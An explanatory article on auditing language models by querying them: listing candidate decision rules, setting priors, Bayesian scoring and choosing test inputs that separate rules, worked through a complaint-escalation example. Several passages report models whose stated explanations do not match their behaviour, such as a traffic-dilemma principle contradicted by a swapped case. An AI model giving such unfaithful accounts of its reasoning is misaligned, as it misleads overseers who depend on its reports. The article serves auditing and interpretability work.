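# Inferring the rules that could explain a model's outputs, and choosing test inputs that tell them apart

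## Why the same outputs fit many rules

People increasingly use language models, which are computer programs that answer text with text, to sort, grade and approve things. Anyone who relies on a model will want to know what rule it uses to decide. No programmer wrote that rule; the model learned it from training on large amounts of text. Working out the rule from the model's internal numbers is slow, when it is possible at all. It is much easier to feed the model inputs and record its outputs, or to ask it to explain itself. But many different rules could have produced the same outputs, and the model's explanation describes only one of them, which may not be the rule it follows.

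Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopping bill. If someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, we can rule out six oranges, but we can't tell from the total alone whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

### Five rules for two outputs

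Suppose a company uses a model to mark customer complaints "escalate" or "do not escalate". The model's stated rule is to escalate a complaint when the customer reports a safety hazard. In the two known cases, it escalated a long message that reported a hazard and mentioned a child, and it did not escalate a short message that did neither. The *audited model* is the model whose rule is in question. The *tester* is the person trying to find that rule, who sees only inputs and outputs.

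A *candidate rule* is a description precise enough to predict the audited model's output on any input in scope. "It takes safety seriously" does not qualify, because nobody could work out from it what the model will do with a given message. Here are five descriptions that do qualify:

| Rule | Escalate if the message | Prior | Long, hazard and child | Short, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | reports a hazard | 0.4 | escalate | do not escalate |
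| B | mentions a child | 0.2 | escalate | do not escalate |
| C | reports a hazard and mentions a child | 0.1 | escalate | do not escalate |
| D | reports a hazard or mentions a child | 0.1 | escalate | do not escalate |
| E | is long | 0.2 | escalate | do not escalate |

The *prior* is the probability that the tester gives a rule before seeing the test results. These figures are assumptions made for the example, and they add up to 1 because the tester assumes for now that one of the five rules is right. The two known outputs don't change the priors, because every rule predicted both.

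Rule A is the *stated rule*, the one that the model's own explanation implies. The other four are *rival rules*, which fit the outputs so far but each differ from the stated rule on some other input. The *consistent set* contains every candidate that fits all the outputs so far, which is currently all five. Machine learning researchers call it the version space. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) defines it formally. A hypothesis *h* is consistent with an observation of input *i* and output *o* exactly when *h*(*i*) = *o*, and the version space is the subset of hypotheses consistent with every observation. In *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis*, Thornton (2026) reduces the remaining work to determining how many candidates are left and which observation to request next.

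Far more than five rules fit the two outputs. Hazard, child and length are three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds of message. A rule must give an answer for each kind, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible rules over these features. The two outputs settle two of the eight answers and leave 2⁶ = 64 rules. Most of the 64 are odd (for example, escalate short messages about children, and long ones about hazards without children), but they all fit the outputs. Real data can leave just as many explanations open. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models list alternative explanations, reports a genetics case in which more than 100 hypotheses remained consistent with the observations.

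### Why more of the same does not help

An output can eliminate a rule only if the rule predicted a different output, so more data doesn't help when all the candidate rules make the same predictions. Suppose the tester pulls a thousand more complaints from the company's files, and each one either is long and mentions a hazard and a child, or is short and mentions neither. The model escalates all of the long ones and none of the short ones. All five rules predicted this, so the tester now has 1,002 outputs but the same five rules, with the same probabilities.

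Files like these are plausible, since a parent whose child has burnt a hand on a heater will probably write at length. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) likewise points out that if two words always occur together in the same order in the text a language model learns from, either or both could be relevant. In the complaint example, "both" is itself ambiguous, because rule C requires hazard and child together, while rule D requires only one of them.

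One of Chen and colleagues' tasks illustrates the problem. The model sees a stack of blocks from directly above and has to propose structures that would look the same from there, with no block floating. The view shows which squares are occupied but not how high the blocks are stacked on each. With three occupied squares and room for three layers, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 structures match. A second view from above would rule out none of them, but a view from the side would rule out some.

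A *test input*, or query, is an input given to the audited model to learn which rule it follows. It is useful when the candidate rules predict different outputs. For example, rules A and D predict that the model will escalate a short message that reports a hazard and mentions no child, while B, C and E predict that it won't. Either result eliminates at least two rules. The five rules agree on only two of the eight kinds of message, the two the tester started with, so a message of any other kind would eliminate at least one rule.

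In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) put sixteen labelled examples in a model's prompt, chosen so that two features always coincided. In one set-up, the texts with label 1 were positive film reviews and those with label 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could track sentiment or topic. They then tested the model on 1,200 examples where the two features pointed to different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often its answers matched each feature. They also tested features such as length, final punctuation and capital letters.

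The models were two versions of GPT-3, queried in January 2023 and long since superseded. On reviews, both versions generally followed sentiment. On tasks about pairs of sentences, the base version tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while the version with extra training on instructions followed the intended label. The examples in the prompt fitted both rules equally well, so a tester who looked only at those examples and assumed that both models followed the intended label would have been wrong about the base version.

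On a third task, judging whether comments were toxic, Si and colleagues saw no clear preference for either feature. This result is ambiguous because the model may mix the two features, or it may follow a third that nobody listed. In the second case, called *misspecification*, the audited model's rule is not among the candidates, so no choice among A to E can fix the problem.

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) compares models trained on two versions of a training text. One version contains only sentences that fit both a grammatical generalisation based on hierarchical structure and one based on linear order. The other adds sentences that support the hierarchical generalisation over the linear one. Differences between the resulting models show the effect of the added sentences.

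A separating input can still mislead. Suppose the short message reads "the kettle gets very hot" and the model does not escalate it. Rule A may be false, or it may be true and the model does not count a hot kettle as a hazard. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made this point about physics a century ago. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that an experiment tests a hypothesis only together with its background assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show whether the hypothesis or an assumption is wrong. The tester can't remove this ambiguity entirely, but the result would be much less ambiguous if the message described a clearer hazard, such as a kettle that caught fire.

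### A rule for the outputs is not a description of the computation

Suppose the queries rule out every rule except A. The tester then has a rule that predicts the model's outputs, but still doesn't know how the model computes them. The model might check for a hazard and stop there, or it might add up a dozen signs of danger and compare the total with a threshold. If both procedures give the same answer on every message, no query can tell them apart.

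There is a real case in arithmetic. For Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company's researchers looked inside its model Claude as it added 36 and 59. They found two paths working in parallel, one producing a rough estimate of the sum and the other working out the last digit exactly. When a user asks the model how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Both methods give 95. As long as both give correct sums, a list of sums, however long, fits the stated method as well as the one the researchers found. (Characteristic mistakes would be a clue, but only where the model makes them.)

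Smaller networks allow cleaner comparisons. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes structurally similar networks that learn modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock face, by qualitatively different algorithms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two networks whose outputs follow exactly the same law, although signals loop back among the units in one and run down a chain in the other. Setting the input and reading the output gives no evidence about which network is which, however many trials one runs. Recording from a single interior unit should give odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

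He and colleagues also trained thirty networks to report whether the bits seen so far in a string contained an odd or even number of ones. All thirty reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

Philosophers distinguish transient underdetermination, which lasts only until better evidence arrives, from permanent underdetermination, which no possible evidence would end. The choice among rules A to E is transiently underdetermined. The choice between two computations with identical outputs is permanently underdetermined for a tester who can only query the model, but not for one who can also inspect its internals.

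Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They tried two different algorithms as explanations of a network that computed "exactly one of these two inputs is true", and found perfect implementations of both in it. This conflicts less than it might seem to with He and colleagues' result, which concerns whether an experiment can settle one particular claim about a mechanism. Often it can, but Méloux and colleagues ask whether the usual criteria single out one complete explanation, which is much harder to achieve.

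Queries can't rule out every rival rule, even when the rivals would give different outputs on some input. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) had models classify strings of words by simple rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'". They note that a model might pass every test of that rule while following "contains 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'". Nobody will think to test the made-up word "zyrpluk", so a tester can reject the second rule only because it seemed improbable before any testing. Tests can establish that a rule predicts the outputs over the range of inputs tried, and that the listed rivals do not.

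### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the standard definition of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against conflating the two. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

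The model's explanation, "I escalated this because it reports a hazard," is plausible under any of the five rules, because the message did report a hazard and hazards are a good reason to escalate. We therefore can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is true.

Taken literally, though, Jacovi and Goldberg's definition concerns the model's reasoning process, which a tester cannot observe through queries. Work that relies on queries needs a narrower definition, in which a *faithful explanation* names the factors that actually determine the model's output. A tester can check whether a factor determines the output by changing only that factor and seeing whether the output changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between mechanistic faithfulness, which requires interventions on the intermediate computation, and behavioural faithfulness,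 which does not. Sherburn and colleagues use the behavioural sense and count an explanation as faithful if it accurately describes what the model does on a wide enough range of new inputs.

The narrower definition has a drawback. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that all such tests are proxies for something nobody observes directly, rest on different assumptions, and can give results that vary between tasks and models.

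Faithfulness also comes in degrees. The model's explanation is right if the model follows rule A, and wrong if it follows B or E, since the hazard then played no part. Under C, the explanation is only partly right, because the hazard and the child both mattered and it leaves out the child. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for a graded notion of faithfulness because any explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a gap in it.

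They also point out that many existing tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The twin networks of He and colleagues show that identical outputs can come from different mechanisms. But if a model's outputs differ from what a stated rule predicts, the model is not following that rule, so queries are better at refuting explanations than at confirming them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues take a similar approach to the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each of their tests aims to rule out one way the reasoning could be unfaithful, and they treat none as proof of faithfulness.

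A single well-chosen input can refute a proposed rule. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a traffic dilemma in which doing nothing would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to do nothing, explaining that, with the numbers equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. The stated principle would have required doing nothing again, whereas a rule of sparing women fits both answers. The first answer alone would have given no reason to doubt the model's explanation. The researchers took only one answer per input, so the switch could be due to chance, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

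### The procedure

The same steps serve for finding a model's rule and for checking the one it states.

1. List the stated rule and as many rivals as fit the outputs so far.
2. Score each candidate: start from its prior and adjust it, by Bayes' rule, according to how well the candidate predicted the outputs on record.
3. Choose a test input on which the leading candidates disagree, ideally the one with the highest expected information gain, meaning the largest average reduction in uncertainty about the rule.
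4. Query the audited model with that input, several times if its answers vary.
5. Update the probabilities. The result is the *posterior*, which serves as the prior for the next round. If none of the candidates predicted the output, go back to the list.
6. Stop when one rule is probable enough for the purpose at hand, when the survivors agree on every input that matters, or when the budget runs out.
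7. Judge the stated rule against what survived. If that is rule E, the company has a filter that responds to length and an explanation about hazards.

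## Listing the candidate rules

Well-chosen test inputs can't make up for a rule missing from the list, so most of the skill is in writing a good list and allowing for the rules it still leaves out.

### Ways to write a rule down

The most orderly option is a formal grammar, which is a fixed set of building blocks and ways to combine them. For the complaints, a grammar might allow the conditions "hazard", "child" and "long", alone or in pairs joined by "and" or "or". That gives nine rules, and a computer can list them all and apply each to any combination of features.

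The drawback is that the tester can't find a rule that the grammar can't express. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) has a clean example. Its researchers built a version of the game Zendo, in which a player looks at scenes of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids and tries to discover a hidden rule, such as "odd number of pieces", by building new scenes and learning whether they obey it. One program had the full grammar and a vision system trained on the scenes. It won 95.5% of the games, and its only failure was the one rule that the grammar could not express. A program that relied on a general model for images and text, with no grammar, won 44.5%. (The gap overstates the value of the grammar, since the first program also had the better vision system.)

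Natural language can express almost any candidate rule, such as "escalate if the customer sounds likely to sue". But a person or a second language model then has to decide which messages fit the rule, and their mistakes will look like evidence about the audited model. Program code avoids this problem because a computer runs it the same way every time. However, a few lines of Python can count words or search for "lizard" but can't recognise a safety hazard.

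In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) give each rule an English description, which determines its prior, and a Python program, which they check against the data. They compared their system with people who had learned, from examples, 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers. With only five rules proposed by a language model, the system matched people's average accuracy far better than an older system that searched up to 500,000 programs. The comparison measures resemblance to human learners rather than success at finding rules, but it suggests that a good source of proposals can replace a great deal of search.

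If a sentence is paired with a program that doesn't do what the sentence describes, the prior applies to one rule and the test results to another. Where no program can express the rule, the tester still needs a language model. Piriyakulkij and colleagues use one in a shopping task to judge whether a product fits a customer's answers. For the complaints, a sensible compromise is to let a language model decide whether a message reports a hazard and have code apply the "and" and "or".

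### Merging rules that behave identically

"Escalate if the message reports a hazard" and "do not escalate unless the message reports a hazard" give the same output for every query. If the tester lists both and gives each a full prior, the same rule is counted twice.

One way to find duplicate rules is to run them as code. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, treat two Python programs as identical if they return the same outputs for the same inputs. On list puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini failed to solve, 32 proposals contained an average of only 7.89 different programs.

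Another way is to rewrite each rule in a standard form and compare the results. *Playing ZendoWorld* does this after using a language model to translate English rules into the grammar. When the translation fails, another language model judges whether two rules match, a step the researchers consider their least reliable.

A standard form can also miss duplicates. The one that Chen and colleagues use for logical expressions ignores order, repetition and some bracketing, so it merges "hazard or child" with "child or hazard". It would not merge either with "not (no hazard and no child)", which means the same thing. In one of their problems, with two yes-or-no inputs, a single observation leaves 40 consistent expressions. Only three input combinations still have an unknown output, so the 40 expressions have at most 2³ = 8 different behaviours. It makes sense for Chen and colleagues to count all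 40 because they are interested in distinct mechanisms, but a tester who can only query the model needs at most eight expressions, one for each behaviour.

With free text, nobody can run two rules on every possible input, so the tester has to compare them on a sample. The sample must be varied, because rules A to E would all look like duplicates on the company's own files. When two rules really are the same, the tester keeps one and gives it their combined probability.

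### Where candidates come from

Listing every possible rule is feasible only for very small problems. Three yes-or-no features allow 256 possible rules, four allow 65,536, and five allow more than four billion. The number of rules grows much more slowly under a restricted grammar. For example, a grammar that allows only single conditions and pairs joined by "and" or "or" gives *n*² rules for *n* features, or 400 rules for twenty features.

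For anything richer, testers usually turn to a *proposer*, a language model that suggests candidate rules. They show it some of the audited model's inputs and outputs and ask what rule could explain them. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) points out that the proposer's suggestions draw on background knowledge as well as on the examples. That knowledge helps more when the audited model follows a sensible rule, such as escalating hazards, than when it follows a silly one, so it's worth asking again with the task description removed and the outputs relabelled 0 and 1.

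The stated rule and its near variants always belong on the list. To write a variant, the tester can add a condition (rule C), add an alternative (rule D), move a threshold, or narrow a term, as in "reports a hazard that has already injured someone". Near variants are easy to overlook because they agree with the stated rule on most inputs.

The list should also include known shortcuts, which are features that are easy to detect and often coincide with the intended one. Examples include length, an option's position in a list, demographic attributes, and the punctuation and capital letters that Si and colleagues tested. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for such features. A language model suggests concepts that might sway a decision, the system edits inputs to vary each concept, and a statistical test checks whether the decisions change. The system discards concepts that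 the audited model mentions in its reasoning. Across three decision tasks and seven models, it rediscovered the gender and race biases that researchers had found by hand in hiring decisions, and also found effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing. Formal writing could easily matter in a complaint, but none of rules A to E mentions it.

### Setting the priors

The usual approach is to give shorter rules more probability. Suppose we write each rule as a string of bits, in a code where no rule's string is the beginning of another's. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains, at most 2^*k* rules can then have a length of *k* bits or less. Because there are so few short rules, each can get a large share of the probability. A prior of 2^(−length) does this, and the total never exceeds 1. The minimum description length principle selects only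 the shortest rule that fits the data, which is too early a choice for an audit, because an audit should keep rival rules until a query eliminates them.

How much to penalise length is a matter of judgement. Piriyakulkij and colleagues use a different formula for each of three tasks: one divided by the length, one divided by the square of the word count, and *e* raised to minus the word count. If we measure length in words throughout, these formulas make "reports a hazard" (three words) about 2.3, 5.4 and 55 times as probable as "reports a hazard or mentions a child" (seven words). A factor of 55 seems too large for four extra words.

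Another method is to define a grammar that generates rules at random and assign each rule its probability of being generated. Suppose we pick one of the three conditions at random and stop there half the time. Otherwise we pick "and" or "or" at random, then one of the two remaining conditions. The probability of "hazard" alone is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The probability of "hazard and child" is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24. "Child and hazard" is the same rule and has the same probability, so together they get 1/12. Each single-condition rule is therefore twice as probable as each two-condition rule.

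This is where the priors in the complaint example come from. Rules B and E got 0.2 each, and C and D got 0.1 each. Rule A got 0.4 because the model stated it, and the tester trusted the model's explanation enough to double the share the grammar gave that rule. A more suspicious tester would not double it.

Any such prior depends on the language we write the rules in. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the choice of language is part of the assumption. "Is long" has two words and "has more than 120 words" has five, though they could be the same rule. As a precaution, the tester can repeat the calculation with a flatter prior. If the most probable rule changes, the tester needs more queries.

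### Do language models prefer simple rules?

A prior that favours simple rules is easier to defend if language models tend to follow such rules, and Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) found some evidence that they do in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. They showed GPT-4 strings of bits with labels that fitted both copying the first bit and taking the majority of three other bits. Across 50 prompts, when they then gave it a string on which the two rules disagreed, its answers matched the simpler rule, copying the first bit. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule, so an inability to use the majority rule does not fully explain the first result.

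The same researchers also trained small networks from scratch. Networks trained on both simple and complex patterns used the simple explanation when it was sufficient, but networks trained only on complex patterns did not. The preference seems to depend on the training, which a tester usually knows little about. I wouldn't put much weight on one experiment with bit strings and an old model, but it modestly supports a mild preference for simple rules.

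Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested which rules language models propose when asked for an explanation. They gave models invented family trees of concepts with some facts missing, and asked for hypotheses that would explain a set of observations. For example, "all rodents are mammals" is a better answer than separate statements that rats are mammals and that squirrels are mammals. On the easier problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o3 nearly always explained the observations, but they gave the simplest explanation noticeably less often, and this gap grew as the trees got deeper. Some models' answers repeated an observation as a hypothesis.

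On the hardest logic problems in Chen and colleagues' study, between 96% and 100% of each model's valid proposals used three or fewer logical operators, and no model found any of the consistent expressions with four or five. This is compatible with the previous result, because a long list of narrow statements can consist entirely of short ones.

In an audit, the kinds of rules the audited model tends to follow are relevant to the prior, while the kinds the proposer tends to suggest affect which rules get listed at all. If the proposer rarely suggests complex rules and the prior also gives them less weight, those rules are penalized twice, and the tester sees only the penalty in the prior.

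### How many of the rules a proposer finds

HypoSpace, Chen and colleagues' test, uses problems small enough for the researchers to enumerate every consistent answer. Besides the block structures, there are causal graphs, where the model must work out which nodes influence which from what happens when someone disturbs one of them, and logical expressions that relate two parents' traits to their offspring's. The researchers usually request as many proposals as there are consistent answers, and calculate three measures:

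- validity, the share of proposals that fit the observations;
- uniqueness, the share of proposals that do not repeat an earlier one;
- recovery, the share of all the consistent answers that the model found.

Each cell gives validity, uniqueness and recovery, in that order, as percentages at the hardest of the three original levels.

| Model | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical expressions |
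|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 / 99 / 99 | 100 / 99 / 99 | 65 / 50 / 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 / 99 / 99 | 100 / 95 / 95 | 52 / 49 / 47 |
| Grok 4 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 41 / 38 / 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98 / 81 / 80 | 99 / 86 / 85 | 41 / 37 / 36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59 / 90 / 51 | 62 / 81 / 49 | 37 / 24 / 24 |
| GPT-4o | 73 / 23 / 7 | 19 / 58 / 14 | 68 / 21 / 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 / 38 / 2 | 11 / 67 / 6 | 67 / 14 / 11 |

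Validity alone is a poor guide. Nearly three quarters of the causal graphs GPT-4o proposed fitted the observations, but it found only 7% of the graphs that did. The strongest models didn't miss valid answers like this until the researchers enlarged the problems to 160 graphs and 125 block structures. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still made only valid proposals, but they recovered 58–72% of the graphs and 65–79% of the structures. Newer models may well do better. For a tester, the logic scores also look worse than they should, because many of the missing expressions behave identically to others.

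The tester also can't rely on the proposer to signal when its list is complete. In the problem with 40 consistent expressions, GPT-4o's output described its list as complete after nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 stopped at 23 and 22, respectively, with the explanation that they had enough.

### Why repeated sampling stalls

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason why asking repeatedly may produce few new rules. Suppose each proposal is an independent draw, and a particular rule has probability *p* of coming up. The probability that it never comes up in *N* draws is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability of finding it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The sum of this last probability over all the rules is the average number of different rules found.

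Now suppose that *K* favourite rules have a total probability of α, which leaves 1 − α for all the others. Each favourite adds at most 1 to the sum, because a probability can't exceed 1. Each of the others adds at most *Np*, and together they add at most *N*(1 − α). The average number of different rules found is therefore at most

*K* + *N*(1 − α).

Suppose a proposer draws from 100 valid rules, five of which have a total probability of 0.98. After 100 draws, the tester will have found on average at most 5 + 100 × 0.02 = 7 different rules. If all 100 rules were equally likely, the tester would have found about 63. With the uneven probabilities, the tester would need at least 2,250 draws to find 50 rules on average.

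The bound doesn't apply directly to the results in the table. With 27 independent draws, even a proposer equally likely to produce each of the 27 block structures would find only about 64% of them on average, but GPT-5 found 99%. Chen and colleagues describe the draws as independent in one place, but elsewhere they say the input for each new proposal includes the earlier ones, and only this second description fits the scores.

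### Getting more varied proposals

The high scores are therefore indirect evidence for an easy remedy, which is to show the proposer its earlier suggestions and ask for something different. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also show the proposer its earlier rules when they ask it to revise them in light of new data.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, helps less. Lee and colleagues found that it gave GPT-4o-mini more varied programs up to a temperature of about 1.33, but going above 1.0 didn't increase the number of correct answers. From 1.67 upwards, many responses contained no usable code unless the researchers excluded the least likely words. Chen and colleagues saw no consistent gain from higher temperatures on their hardest logic problems. Tripling the number of proposals changed recovery by +1.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4, −1.4 for GPT-4o and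 −9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Extra proposals can't remove rules from a list, so the decreases presumably reflect variation between runs.

Asking for variety outright works better. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), a study of about 1.1 million poems from 16 models, concludes that models which usually repeat themselves can still produce varied work, and recommends asking for unique content. Lee and colleagues first ask the model for a list of distinct concepts, such as arithmetic or counting, and then for one rule based on each. Out of eight proposals, the average number of different rules rose from 4.12 to 4.71 for GPT-4o and from 4.58 to 5.58 for Llama 3.1 70B. The share of problems solved rose from 47.6% to 50.9% for GPT-4o and from 39.6% to 44.6% for Llama. There was no consistent gain with only one proposal per problem, so the benefit probably comes from variety. The benefit is modest,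 though, and on average more than three of GPT-4o's eight proposals still repeated another rule.

Another batch prompt, verbalized sampling, asks for several answers in one call with a probability for each. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes a version that tells the model to sample from the full distribution of responses. *Sample What You Say* (2026) warns that restoring variety is not the same as matching a particular distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) states the problem in its title. So the tester can use such a prompt to collect rules, but shouldn't use the probabilities as priors without checking them.

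In stratified decoding, the tester requests rules one level of complexity at a time. In Chen and colleagues' logic task, the levels were expressions with no operators, then one, then two, and so on. Recovery was higher than when models were only shown their earlier proposals for four of the seven models, by up to 9 percentage points (GPT-4o). It was lower for the other three, by as much as 19.2 points (DeepSeek-R1). The main gain was in complex expressions. No model had found any without stratification, but with it Grok 4 found 17.2% and three other models found 3.4%. However, the researchers divided the proposals among the levels according to how many consistent expressions each level contained. A tester wouldn't know those numbers and would have to guess, perhaps by requesting ten rules with one condition, ten with two and ten with three.

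### The candidate "none of these"

The list A to E leaves out four of the nine rules in the grammar for the complaints, such as "reports a hazard or is long", and there will be others that nobody has thought of. The tester can allow for them by adding a catch-all candidate, "none of these", with a prior of, say, 0.1. The other priors then shrink by a tenth, so rule A's prior falls from 0.4 to 0.36.

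The tester can score the catch-all only if it makes predictions. For any kind of message that the tester hasn't tried yet, a simple choice is to have it give equal probability to "escalate" and "do not escalate", because for each kind, half of the 256 possible rules over the three features escalate it. For a kind that the tester has already tried, the catch-all should predict the same output as before. Otherwise the thousand extra complaints from the company's files would drive the catch-all's probability almost to zero, even though they provide no information about the other six kinds of message.

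If the tester finds a message for which every listed rule makes the wrong prediction, the probability of each listed rule drops to zero and the probability of the catch-all rises to one. The tester then knows to write more rules. Without a catch-all, Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero.

Its prior should depend on how the tester made the list. If the tester enumerated the rules exhaustively, it only has to cover rules that the grammar can't express, like the one that the best program in *Playing ZendoWorld* failed on. If the tester sampled rules from a proposer, its prior should be larger, even if the proposer has started to repeat itself. The lopsided proposer in the example above would repeat itself almost constantly while 93 of the 100 rules were still unfound.

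## Scoring the candidate rules against the model's answers

Once the tester has a list of candidate rules with priors, Bayes' rule determines how each new output changes their probabilities. For a candidate rule *r* and the outputs *D* observed so far,

P(*r* | *D*) = P(*r*) × P(*D* | *r*) / P(*D*).

P(*r*) is the prior and P(*r* | *D*) is the posterior. P(*D* | *r*) is the *likelihood*, the probability that the audited model would give these outputs if it followed *r*. To compute the posteriors, the tester multiplies each candidate's prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by P(*D*), the sum of the products over all the candidates, so that the posteriors add up to 1.

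### Hard and noisy rules

A hard rule allows no exceptions, so a single contrary answer from the model reduces its likelihood to zero. Later answers can't raise it again, because the likelihoods of the answers are multiplied together. A noisy (or fuzzy) rule describes what the model usually does, so a contrary answer only makes it less probable.

Suppose the tester assumes a 10% error rate in the complaint example. Whichever rule the model follows, it then gives the output that rule predicts with probability 0.9 and the other output with probability 0.1. The rules predict different outputs for a short message that reports a hazard and mentions no child, so the tester sends one, and the model does not escalate it.

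| Rule | Escalate if the message | Prior | Prediction | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior if rules are hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | reports a hazard | 0.40 | escalate | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0 |
| B | mentions a child | 0.20 | do not escalate | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| C | reports a hazard and mentions a child | 0.10 | do not escalate | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
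| D | reports a hazard or mentions a child | 0.10 | escalate | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |
| E | is long | 0.20 | do not escalate | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The products add up to 0.50, so each posterior is twice its product. The stated rule, A, has dropped from most probable to fourth. The two outputs the tester started with still make no difference, because they multiply every likelihood by 0.9 × 0.9, which cancels. If the list also included "none of these" with a prior of 0.1, that candidate would stay at 0.1, because it gave the output a probability of 0.5, the same as the listed rules did on average. The other posteriors would each be a tenth smaller.

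The odds of A against B went from 2:1 to 2:9. With a 10% error rate, every answer on which two rules disagree multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 in favor of the rule that predicted it. The factor is 19 for a 5% error rate and 99 for 1%. A tester who assumes fewer errors therefore needs fewer answers to reach a conclusion, but will be more confidently wrong if the assumption is false.

A noisy rule can regain probability after a wrong prediction. Suppose the tester follows the message about a kettle that gets very hot with a short one about a kettle that caught fire, and this time the model escalates. A and D predicted that and the others didn't, so the second answer exactly cancels the first and all five rules return to their priors. With hard rules, the first answer would have eliminated A and D and the second B, C and E, so a single ambiguous message would have left the tester with no candidates.

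The 10% error rate is an assumption, and the outputs can contradict it. If the tester had the thousand extra complaints from the company's files and found no exceptions among them, 10% would be far too high for messages of those two kinds, because the probability of a thousand answers without an error would be 0.9^1000, or about 10^−46. Errors could still be more common on mixed cases, such as a short message with a hazard. A tester who doesn't know the error rate can assign a probability to each of several possible rates and average the likelihood over them.

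### Random answers and steady exceptions

A candidate rule may have a 10% error rate because it is wrong about some messages or because the model deviates from it at random. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message may get different answers. If the audited model follows rule A but deviates at random on one answer in ten, the tester can send each message five times and take the majority answer, which will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

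Alternatively, the model may follow rule A on nine messages out of ten and always contradict it on the tenth, perhaps because it never counts a hot kettle as a hazard. Repeating the tenth message can't average this out. We can multiply the likelihoods of outputs only if the outputs are independent given the rule. Suppose the tester sends the hot-kettle message ten times, gets the same answer each time, and scores the answers as ten independent results. The odds of B against A then rise by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion, even though the one message justifies a factor of only 9.

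It's therefore better to repeat a message just often enough to learn the model's usual answer, score that answer once, and move on to a different message of the same kind. Ten messages about fires, electric shocks and gas leaks provide much more evidence than ten copies of one message. If the exceptions have something in common, the tester should stop treating them as errors and add a new candidate rule, such as "reports a hazard other than heat".

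### Applying a plain-language rule to an input

To calculate a likelihood, the tester has to know what each rule predicts. If a rule is written in plain language, the tester has to get its predictions from code or a judge, and each adds its own errors.

If a language model translates the rule into code, a bad translation will be wrong in the same way every time. "Reports a hazard" might become a search for "fire", "burn" and "shock", which would miss a gas leak. Every escalated message about a gas leak would count against rule A, even if the audited model followed rule A. The tester can catch many such mistakes by first running the code on messages where the right answer is obvious.

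The other option is to have a language model apply the rule directly. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) does this with a collection of rules written in plain language. Its likelihood gives a 5% probability to any output that differs from the prediction, so one misjudged input can't eliminate a rule.

A judge's errors add to the audited model's own. If the judge misreads 5% of messages and the audited model independently deviates from its rule on 10%, the prediction and the output will disagree on 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14% of messages. The tester should score with an error rate of 14%, which reduces the factor of 9 to about 6. The errors may not be independent, though. If both are language models with similar training, both may fail to count a hot kettle as a hazard. Rule A will then fit well, but "hazard" will mean something narrower than the company thinks.

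### Revising the list as answers arrive

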